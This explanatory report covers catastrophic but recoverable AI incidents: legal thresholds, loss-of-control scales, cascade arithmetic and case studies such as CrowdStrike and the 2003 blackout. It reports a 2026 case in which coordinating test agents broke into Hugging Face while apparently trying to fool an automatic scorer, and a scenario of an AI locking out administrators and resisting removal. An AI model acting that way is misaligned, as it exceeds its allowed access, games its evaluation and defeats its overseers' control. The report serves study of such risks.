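# Catastrophic but non-existential AI incidents and how they could cascade through society

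## What counts as a catastrophic but recoverable AI incident

A catastrophic but recoverable AI incident is an event in which an AI system materially contributes to mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and from which society can recover. It is more severe than the everyday failures of AI products but less severe than an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The damage may spread well beyond the first failure because hospitals, power grids, payment systems and governments depend on one another.

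"CyberChain Reaction", a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux of the American think tank RAND, illustrates the scale of such an incident. In the summary by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, an AI system locks human administrators out of the infrastructure behind critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery takes a long time.

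The scenario is fictional, but it includes most of the elements that matter. The system behaves as an AI agent, carrying out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human direction. The lockout is the trigger, the first failure or attack before anything spreads. What happens to the hospitals and ports is a cascade, in which one failure causes others, so that total harm exceeds the harm of the first failure. The severity depends on resilience, the ability to keep essential functions going during a shock and restore the rest afterwards. While officials cannot tell whether a hostile state or a software fault is responsible, they have a problem of attribution, or establishing who or what caused an incident. If the episode makes a larger future danger visible to the public or to governments without itself being an existential catastrophe, it is also a warning shot.

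### A ladder of severity

The least severe category includes most of what newspapers report about AI going wrong. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, which Perset and Aranda (2024) wrote for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, provides terms for this category. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that has not caused such harm but plausibly could is an AI hazard, a term that includes near misses.

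A serious AI incident involves at least one death, serious harm to someone's health, or comparably grave damage of another kind. Some serious incidents are also AI disasters, which disrupt the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. Perset and Aranda adapted this definition of disaster from those of the United Nations and the Red Cross, and it sets no numerical threshold.

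*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Drexel and Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, extends the idea of capacity by ranking events according to who has to respond. An emergency requires local crisis managers, and a disaster requires regional ones. A catastrophe requires the highest levels of state response, and its effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged. An existential event threatens to overwhelm every state.

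A drawback of ranking incidents by capacity is that the same event ranks higher in some countries than in others. Sixty deaths from a failed hospital network would strain a small island state far more than they would Japan. But capacity is a better guide than the death toll to whether a society will recover, and an incident belongs in this category only if recovery is possible.

A global catastrophe does serious harm across the world, whether or not humanity can recover from it. A catastrophic AI incident can be global or confined to one country. Existential catastrophe is the most severe category, distinguished by its permanence.

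Definitions of "catastrophic" vary widely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reserves the word for harm on the order of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. American state law sets the threshold at a few dozen casualties, so two people who agree that AI poses a "catastrophic risk" may be using thresholds that differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

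### Where laws and agencies draw the line

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage and losses (archived in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

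Besides meeting the numerical thresholds, the incident must involve a model that has done at least one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The test excludes lawful activity of the federal government and risks from information the public could find elsewhere in much the same form.

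New York now uses the same numbers and the same list, according to the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Some older summaries give outdated figures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives a threshold of 100 or more deaths, which was correct in December 2025, and a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives more than 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under that version, a fall in the value of shares is not damage to property, so a crash in share prices cannot by itself bring an event over the $1 billion threshold.

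Both states also set a lower threshold, the "critical safety incident", which developers must report. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but a single death or bodily injury is enough if it results from theft of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work) or from loss of control over the model. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, also qualifies if the behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Developers must report within 15 days of discovery in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury.

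The European Union sets a much lower threshold. Article 3(49) of its AI Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as one that leads directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to a person's health, "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Jones Walker (2025) notes that reporting deadlines run from two to fifteen days, depending on severity and type. Because disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible to count, a national blackout that engineers fully repair in two days would seem to qualify only through the deaths or property damage it caused.

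The last standard comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011 to identify the events that most threaten the country. Stix and colleagues report that its economic threshold for a national-level event was more than $100 million in direct losses for earthquakes, floods, hurricanes, wildfires and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion or more for cyberattacks on data.

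| Definition | Human harm | Money | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, serious AI incident | One death, or serious harm to health | No figure | None on the type of AI |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | One death, or serious harm to health | No figure | Infrastructure disruption must be irreversible |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act, catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Frontier model, single incident, listed conduct |
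| US Strategic National Risk Assessment, economic test | Not part of this test | More than $100 million, or at least $1 billion for attacks on data | Depends on the type of event |

Suppose that an AI agent built on a frontier model attacks a regional power company with no human supervising it. The attack costs $300 million, and one patient on a home ventilator dies. The OECD and the EU would class this as a serious incident because someone died. The damage also exceeds the American $100 million threshold for attacks on physical infrastructure. But both the damage and the death toll are far below the catastrophic thresholds in California and New York. If the developer had lost control of the agent, though, the single death would make the attack a critical safety incident that the developer must report.

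Definitions based on deaths, serious injuries and property damage can also miss real cases. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident deserves international attention and applies them to ten cases. One case is the chatbot Grok's production of non-consensual sexual deepfakes, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. This clearly fits the OECD's heading of rights violations, but it may not count at all under the other three measures. The paper also gives the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, yet stays below both American thresholds.

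The gap most relevant to cascades comes from the list of conduct in the California and New York definitions of "catastrophic risk". Legislators wrote those definitions with misuse and rogue behaviour in mind, but an ordinary malfunction can do as much damage. For example, a botched update to a widely used model could halt payments across a continent and cost $5 billion without involving a weapon, a cyberattack, a crime or a model evading anyone's control. On a plain reading, that would not be a "catastrophic risk" under either state's definition.

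### Degrees of lost control

Stix and colleagues wanted a finer scale for loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively direct, manage or stop an AI system. Many catastrophic AI incidents would fall outside this category, such as a terrorist attack aided by a model that follows the terrorist's instructions. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that qualified as loss of control, and kept the 12 with enough detail to estimate the economic cost.

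They rate each scenario on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system from doing more and by halting the process it has already set off. They compare persistence to a row of falling dominoes, where interrupting the harm means stopping the row partway. Recovery, or standing the fallen dominoes back up, is a separate task, and a society can be good at one and poor at the other.

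The scale has three degrees. Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain. Their examples are a coding agent that wiped a company's production database against instructions and a shopping agent that bought something without asking. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and containing it is difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control causes permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were classed as bounded and four as strict. The bounded category is very wide, ranging from a few billion dollars of damage to a world war that leaves survivors able to rebuild.

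Stix and colleagues measure severity by economic cost and, because the scenarios rarely describe persistence in detail, use the same dollar figure for persistence. This is the weak point of their method, because every scenario must then fall on the graph's diagonal. A $10 billion outage that engineers fix by evening would land on the same spot as a $10 billion corruption of medical records that lasts two years, although the second should worry a planner more. They argue that longer blackouts, heatwaves and banking crises tend to cost more, which is true, but this tendency can't show which of two equally costly events would be harder to stop.

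Another problem with measuring severity in money is that deaths among poor people, or in poor countries, barely change the economic total. Stix and colleagues concede that cost may not be the ideal proxy, and suggest that later work might score harm to health or wellbeing directly.

Apollo's lower boundary is also debatable. It is the highest of the Homeland Security figures, $1 billion for attacks on data, adjusted for inflation to about $1.4 billion. An AI-driven attack on physical infrastructure costing $500 million would be a national-level event by the 2011 assessment but only a "deviation" on Apollo's scale.

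### What AI incidents have done so far

As of late 2026, no publicly recorded AI incident has crippled hospitals and ports across a country, as happens in the RAND scenario. Most of the incidents researchers have catalogued are smaller or more diffuse. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) manually coded 499 incidents from two public databases, all involving systems that generate text, images, audio or video. Most incidents resulted from how people used the systems, often through malicious use, and most of the harm fell on people who had not used the system involved. By contrast, an earlier analysis of AI incidents in general found that the direct user was usually the one harmed.

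The databases have limits that matter for large events. They record single events, so they tend to miss harm that builds up over months. Much of what they include depends on press attention. When a report did not make clear whether anyone was hurt, Li and colleagues coded the worst plausible outcome. This is sensible for sorting types of harm, but it makes the dataset useless for adding up damage.

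The ten cases that Gomez and colleagues tested extend into 2026 and include AI-assisted cyber-espionage by a state-sponsored group, an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and an alleged plot to use ricin. Five cases met the threshold for international escalation, two met only the threshold for an alert, and three met neither. One of those three, a case of military AI targeting, did not qualify because existing rules exempt military use, so this kind of count would omit any deaths such a system contributed to, however many there were.

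Gomez and colleagues also describe harms with no beginning or end, which they call standing conditions. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The figure does not establish that ChatGPT caused any of these cases. But if even a modest share were attributable to it, the total harm could exceed that of many disasters, and a rule that covers only "a single incident" would exclude it.

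The record on financial losses is less settled. Stix and colleagues judged in November 2025 that no AI-related event had yet reached their $1.4 billion threshold. That judgement does not cover 2026, and a single large theft could overturn it. Whether a theft counted would depend largely on whether AI "materially" contributed to the loss. If thieves spend months preparing, trick employees, and hijack one AI tool along the way, deciding this requires a judgement about what would have happened without the tool.

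### How one failure becomes many

A small trigger can start a large cascade. Chin draws here on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, in which minor failures in complex, tightly connected systems combine in ways nobody foresaw, even when the individual parts seem to work as intended.

The simplest model has a single quantity, the branching number R: the average number of further failures that each failure causes directly. Start with one trigger. On average it causes R failures, each of those causes R more, and so the expected total is 1 + R + R² + R³ and so on. There is a shortcut to the sum. Each failure that the trigger causes begins a cascade of its own, with the same expected size as the whole. Calling that size T gives T = 1 + R × T, and therefore, for any R below 1,

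T = 1/(1 − R).

At R = 0.5, the expected total is 2 failures, counting the trigger. At 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. A few extra connections between systems can therefore add many expected failures if R is already close to 1, but very few if it is well below 1.

Individual cascades can differ widely from these averages. Suppose the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for many small independent chances. Then at R = 0.9, about 41 per cent of triggers cause no further failure, although the average cascade has ten failures, including the trigger. A few very large cascades raise the average, so an operator who has seen a dozen small ones still knows little about how large the next will be.

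At R = 1 the formula breaks down, because T = 1 + T has no finite solution. Every cascade in the model still dies out, but rare, enormous ones make the average size infinite. When R is above 1, a cascade can continue forever. With the same random pattern and R = 1.5, the chance of this is about 58 per cent. In reality, such a cascade ends when nothing is left for it to break, or when people cut connections and bring R back below 1.

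The formula gives every failure equal weight, although losing a hospital matters more than losing a photo-sharing site. It also assumes that R stays constant, but R can change as repair crews work and batteries drain. Finally, it assumes that failures only spread outward, but many systems depend on each other. A power company needs telephones to coordinate repairs and the telephone network needs power, so a failure can come back to where it started.

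Many organisations may run the same AI model from the same supplier, so a fault in it can cause a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component, supplier or model. The cascade then starts in many places at once. If each failure causes R further failures on average, with R below 1, then N initial failures lead to an expected total of N/(1 − R), as long as the separate cascades do not overlap. A thousand simultaneous failures with R = 0.5 would lead to about two thousand in total, while a single initial failure would need R = 0.9995 to reach the same expected total.

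## How one AI failure can hit many organisations at once

An AI incident can begin in three main ways: people misuse a working system, a system malfunctions inside a service that others depend on, or an AI agent acts outside its instructions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) instead sorts causes into misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend) and systemic risks that no single actor intends, and treats accidents as something that makes all three worse. This section treats malfunction as a separate cause because the largest technology failures of recent years have been accidents.

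### Triggers in 2025 and 2026

Misuse accounts for the most documented cases. In October 2026 a cybercriminal used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and Microsoft described a hacker who had automated attacks on hundreds of organisations with an AI tool, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*. The newsletter Big Technology reports that a group used models from three developers against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. None of these hacks brought down a major institution, but AI let one attacker work on more targets at once, and at lower cost. Researchers at the security company Claroty needed 28 minutes and about $6 of AI use to build working attacks on the kind of refrigeration system that hackers had just hit in French supermarkets. Nobody has confirmed that the supermarket hackers used AI.

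Someone could also misuse AI to develop a pathogen. The evidence here is only of planning. Big Technology cites an Anthropic report on a scientist who used the company's model Claude to plan research that could make bird flu more transmissible. Anyone attempting this would still need a laboratory and some expertise. A pandemic would disable many organisations at once by making their staff ill, and a supplier could not end it by withdrawing a product.

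There is much less evidence about AI malfunctioning inside an essential service. In the most alarming case, Big Technology reported that armed American troops almost boarded a Chinese ship in 2026, and that the military called off the operation at the last moment when it realised it had relied on a chatbot's inaccurate output. The consequences could have been very serious, but this was one bad decision in one organisation, so we can learn little from it about how a malfunction would spread through hospitals or banks. The best evidence about that comes from failures of ordinary software.

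### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public collection of AI models and datasets. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the break-in as the first publicly known case of an autonomous agent system designing and carrying out such an attack. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test, ExploitGym, in which some problems may have no solution. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, and on an internal research prototype.

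According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), there were about 17,600 recorded actions from 9 to 13 July. They stopped after Hugging Face's security team cut network access. Hugging Face had found the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. It told the public on 16 July, when it did not know who was responsible.

OpenAI, which learned about the attack from Hugging Face, took longer to understand what had happened. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. The next day staff found evidence that their own agents were the attackers, and the company said so publicly on 21 July.

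The harm described in these accounts was limited, and nowhere close to mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It also reports that the company found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and that its published software was checked and found clean. Hugging Face was still assessing whether the breach had affected customer data.

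How the attack grew matters more here than the damage it did. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board and that about 700 of them gradually joined the attack. They concluded that the agents could already produce test answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas early reports had said the agents were stealing answers. The agents were copies of the same models, with the same task and a shared channel, so their failures were not independent.

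Hugging Face's defenders ran into a shared weakness too. They first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. A hospital or bank in the same position might not have had a substitute ready.

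The public account is still incomplete. METR and Redwood studied 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI asked them to examine, but Forlini reports that the activity leading up to the breach began in May. OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents, so it is hard to judge how much the instructions contributed.

### The arithmetic of a shared supplier

Take 100 organisations, each of which fails on 1 per cent of days. On an average day, one of them is down. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly k organisations fail on the same day is

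P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100−k),

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k organisations out of 100. Adding up the chances for k = 10 and above gives about 0.000000076. Ten or more would fail together on roughly one day in 13 million, or once in 36,000 years.

If all 100 organisations instead depend on one supplier, whose product fails on 1 per cent of days and stops every customer, the average is still one failure a day. But the failures now come all at once, with all 100 organisations stopping together three or four times a year.

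The average number of failures is a poor guide to the damage, because neighbouring organisations can cover for only a limited number at once. Suppose 100 organisations each fail on 1% of days, and their neighbours can cover for up to five failures a day, as hospitals do when they take in each other's patients. If the failures are independent, an average of about 0.0006 organisations a day are left without cover, or one every four and a half years. If all 100 fail together because they share a supplier, 95 are left without cover on each bad day. That averages 0.95 a day, about 1,500 times as many.

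Real organisations fall between these extremes, but even a small shared dependence makes simultaneous failure much more likely. If 99 per cent of each organisation's failures have local causes and only 1 per cent come from the supplier, the supplier fails on one day in 10,000, and all 100 customers go down together about once every 27 years. An engineer who studied the failure log would correctly conclude that nearly all the failures were local, but might never have seen a simultaneous failure, which matters most.

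### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A faulty configuration file from CrowdStrike, which sells security software for business computers, caused one of the best-documented common-mode failures of recent years. CrowdStrike's Windows program, called a sensor, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent the file to its sensors to help them detect new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

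The file's format had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. Earlier files had accepted anything in the last field, so neither the sensor nor CrowdStrike's tests had ever needed the missing value. The new file required it, so the sensor tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking tool had approved the file because the tool was designed as if the sensor would supply 21 values (CrowdStrike, *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, 2024).

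The error reached so many machines because the file bypassed two precautions that applied to new versions of the sensor itself. CrowdStrike released those versions in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files of this type skipped both precautions so that CrowdStrike could keep up with new threats. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had affected about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices belonged to large organisations running critical services.

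The CrowdStrike outage led airlines to cancel thousands of flights. It also disrupted large banks, US government systems and emergency services in several countries, and briefly closed some factories and ports. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned the internet-facing systems of 2,232 American hospitals and detected disruption at 759 (34 per cent). They judged that 239 of the 1,098 affected services were directly related to patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Their method could detect that a service had stopped responding, but not whether staff worked around the problem or patients were harmed.

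The usual estimate of the CrowdStrike outage's cost is $5.4 billion in direct losses to the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. The insurance firm Parametrix produced it from a model run within days of the outage. Healthcare accounted for $1.94 billion of the losses and banking for $1.15 billion. About a quarter of the companies were disrupted, including every airline, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024). The estimate omits smaller firms, most foreign ones and any knock-on losses, so the true total was probably higher. Parametrix expected insurers to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the loss. A second firm, CyberCube, estimated insured losses at between $400 million and $1.5 billion, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

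Repair was slow because withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to go to each machine. Under Microsoft's instructions, they had to start it from a USB stick and, in some cases, enter a recovery key for the encrypted disk. Most of the hospital services that Tully and colleagues tracked returned within six hours, but 43 were out for more than two days. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online.

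CrowdStrike's product contains AI models, but the company says the faulty file was separate from them. A faulty AI update could still spread in the same way, because a change to a model on the developer's servers can reach every customer who has not chosen to stay on an older version. The fault would probably be easier to repair, since the developer could restore the old model centrally, but it could be much harder to detect. The crash of eight million computers was obvious, whereas a model that had started to misread scans or approve the wrong payments would still produce plausible answers, and its users would keep acting on them.

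### Cloud outages

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power and software over the internet, concentrate risk similarly. In October 2025, faults at Amazon Web Services and then at Microsoft Azure each interrupted many unrelated businesses. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for websites, did the same. According to *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), a change to a database doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare sent to every machine in its network. The file exceeded the size limit in the traffic-routing software, which then failed. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

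Haste is a less convincing explanation for the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026. Microsoft had introduced the underlying defect in July, in an update that it rolled out carefully over several weeks. The staged rollout did not catch the defect, and more than three months passed without trouble. The company also maintained two different gateway systems so that one could take over from the other. On 12 November, in a routine use of this backup arrangement, its Teams service moved from the alternative gateway to the main one, which also handles email. Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway servers were out of action at the time for an unrelated reason, and the extra load exposed the defect, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

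Traffic from the failed servers then moved to the remaining ones and overloaded them, until the fault had affected more than 80 per cent. Microsoft's email service and the products that depend on it were down for nearly 24 hours, with problems in more than 70 countries, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). British hospitals cancelled some operations. The Anderson Economic Group estimated losses of about $7 billion, and Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses of $300 million to $500 million, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026). Microsoft said neither a cyberattack nor AI caused the outage.

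Several other failures came within weeks, including an outage at a Google data centre in London and a nationwide stop to US flights. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) attributes the London outage to a power fault and the US stop to a router replacement. These causes are unrelated, so outages that happen close together are not necessarily a common-mode failure.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

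An organisation worried about depending on one AI supplier might choose a different model from the ones other organisations use. This protects them as a group only if the models fail on different occasions.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) is the classic theoretical treatment of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In its model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor, who sells the same ranking to everyone. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, both firms will rationally buy the vendor's ranking even though both would do better if neither did.

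Suppose, for example, that two firms take turns to hire from three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to an employer. Each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and a vendor's ranking does so 60 per cent of the time. Errors follow the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking becomes less likely the further it departs from the true order. Each firm gains by buying the vendor's ranking, whatever the other does. But if both buy it, the two people hired are worth 2.474 in total on average, compared with 2.481 if neither does. When the firms share a ranking, the second to hire must take the runner-up on a list that may be wrong. With its own ranking, it has a chance to spot a good candidate whom the first firm overlooked.

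The loss in this example is tiny, about a quarter of a per cent, but it illustrates Kleinberg and Raghavan's point that monoculture can make collective decisions worse even if the shared algorithm never breaks down.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines whether separately built language models behave like a single algorithm. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, it measures how often they chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the 71-model leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, pairs that were both wrong agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. On the 349-model leaderboard, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by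 chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A customer who bought both for variety would have gained almost none.

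The comparison with chance probably exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and capable people fall for them too. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. This makes the 60 per cent figure a less reliable measure of how much the models' common origins contribute to their shared errors. But errors that several models make at once still harm a hospital, whatever the cause.

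Copies of a single model make even more similar errors. If N forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, together they are equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between agents running on the same model, so ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. As a group, the agents were right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than the 70.2 per cent for one agent working alone. Running several copies of a model to check one another therefore adds much less safety than the same number of independent checkers would.

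Some economists and philosophers think the worry about monoculture goes too far. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without a job whether employers share one hiring algorithm or use several. They add that bias may be easier to find and remove when a single algorithm produces all the results. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. But the first argument depends on competition for a fixed number of places, so it doesn't apply to hospitals or payment systems, any number of which can fail on the same day.

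### One patch for everyone, and one flaw

A shared supplier can also repair every customer at once. The security expert Bruce Schneier helped write a 2003 warning about Microsoft's dominance, but in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) he found three weaknesses in the case against monocultures. First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their networks, settings and defences, which is partly why the Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity costs money and requires expertise, and one system secured by experts may be safer than two secured by amateurs. Third, two suppliers provide little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties in South American fields.

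This defence came under strain in autumn 2026. AI tools had become very good at finding flaws in old software, and so many serious ones came to light that security workers began to talk of "Black October". The worst was in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of the websites whose server software outsiders can identify. Two teams using AI found it independently. According to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, the maintainers gave 18 hours' notice of a patch, but details leaked more than 12 hours before the patch was due. Governments advised affected organisations to disconnect their systems, and several European government websites went dark.

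The patch arrived on 21 October. As Schneier's argument would predict, this single fix could protect tens of millions of sites, but it did not reach all of them. Sundararajan's *Black October* describes how the first release left out older versions of PHP and how volunteers did much of the patching. Meanwhile, Cloudflare saw attempted attacks rise from thousands to millions. According to Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, professionals once needed weeks or months to turn a newly found flaw into a working attack, and AI models can now do it in hours.

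Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used file-transfer tool curl, told Reuters that the software flaws AI finds tend to be exotic and hard to exploit. Attempts to exploit flaws can also fail, and attackers can no longer use a flaw once defenders have found and fixed it. However, AI-written code could add new flaws. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) warned that programmers who rely on the same assistants may put similar weaknesses into the software of many companies.

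Suppliers can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it in stages, but customers who are still waiting for it remain exposed to attack. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1 per cent of the machines that later crashed, and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since adopted staged releases for such files. It had not staged this one because the file was a rapid response to new threats. Even a short delay can matter, since attackers needed only hours to exploit the PHP flaw.

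## How failures spread through power, communications and transport

Failures also spread through power, communications and transport networks, even between organisations that share no supplier. When one part of a network fails, its load can shift onto the parts around it and make them fail too. Two networks can also be interdependent, meaning that each needs the other to work, so damage to one can spread to the other and back again.

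### How load moves to neighbouring lines

When a transmission line goes out of service, its power moves almost instantly to the remaining lines. Suppose five identical lines share the flow into a city, and each carries 75 per cent of its capacity. If one fails, the other four carry 94 per cent each and keep working. If a second fails, the last three would have to carry 125 per cent each, so they all switch off. If the five lines had started at 85 per cent, a single failure would have shut them all down, because the other four would have had to carry 106 per cent each.

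The branching number therefore depends on how much spare capacity is left. In the first example, the first failure causes no others and the second causes three. Grid operators try to keep the grid "N-1 secure", which means it can lose any one component without overloading the rest. After each loss, they have to rebuild that margin before the next, by adjusting power stations or cutting off some customers.

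### The blackout of August 2003

FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, lost this margin on 14 August 2003 without knowing it. The most detailed account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

The trouble started shortly after 14:14, when the program that alerted FirstEnergy's control room to problems stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The company had no alert for a failure of the program itself. At 14:41 the main server running the program failed. The program moved automatically to a backup server, still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but they did not check with the control room. The alarms still did not work, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy.

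FirstEnergy had already lost a large generating unit at 13:31. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three of its 345-kilovolt lines touched trees that had grown too tall, and switched off. All three were within their rated limits, at 44, 88 and 93 per cent. But each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, which heated up and sagged. From 15:39, sixteen of the smaller 138-kilovolt lines serving Cleveland and Akron also failed.

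People outside FirstEnergy could see parts of this. A neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly switched off, but a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the call. Staff at a nuclear plant rang repeatedly about voltage spikes. FirstEnergy's computers were still collecting accurate data and sending it to other companies, so the information needed to recognise the danger existed all afternoon. An operator did not tell the technicians that they had "something seriously sick" until 15:42.

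At 16:05:55 a badly overloaded 138-kilovolt line sagged into a tree. Two seconds later a major line called Sammis-Star switched off while carrying more than 120 per cent of its rating. The line had no short circuit, but its protective relay, which disconnects a line when the current is high and the voltage low, worked as designed, because a severe overload can produce the same readings as a distant short circuit. The task force concluded that this was the last moment at which anyone could have prevented the wider blackout. Cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron beforehand would have been enough, about one-fortieth of the 61,800 megawatts that the blackout eventually cut off. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for making such a cut, and its operators did not try to make one by hand.

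For the next few minutes the grid settled after each loss. At 16:10:36, lines across Michigan began to switch off within fractions of a second of each other. Two and a half seconds later, the only remaining route for power into Detroit, Toledo and Cleveland ran anticlockwise around Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 megawatts to 3,700. Relays along the route disconnected more lines, and power stations shut down to avoid damage. By 16:13 the region had lost more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants. FirstEnergy's main lines had failed over an hour, while the rest of the collapse took seven minutes.

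The relays raised the branching number when it mattered most. The task force estimated that if relays in Ohio and Michigan had not acted so fast, overloaded lines might have lasted another 15 minutes to an hour before sagging into something. That could have given people enough time to notice and act. The relays were meant to protect equipment, and nobody had coordinated their settings to stop a cascade.

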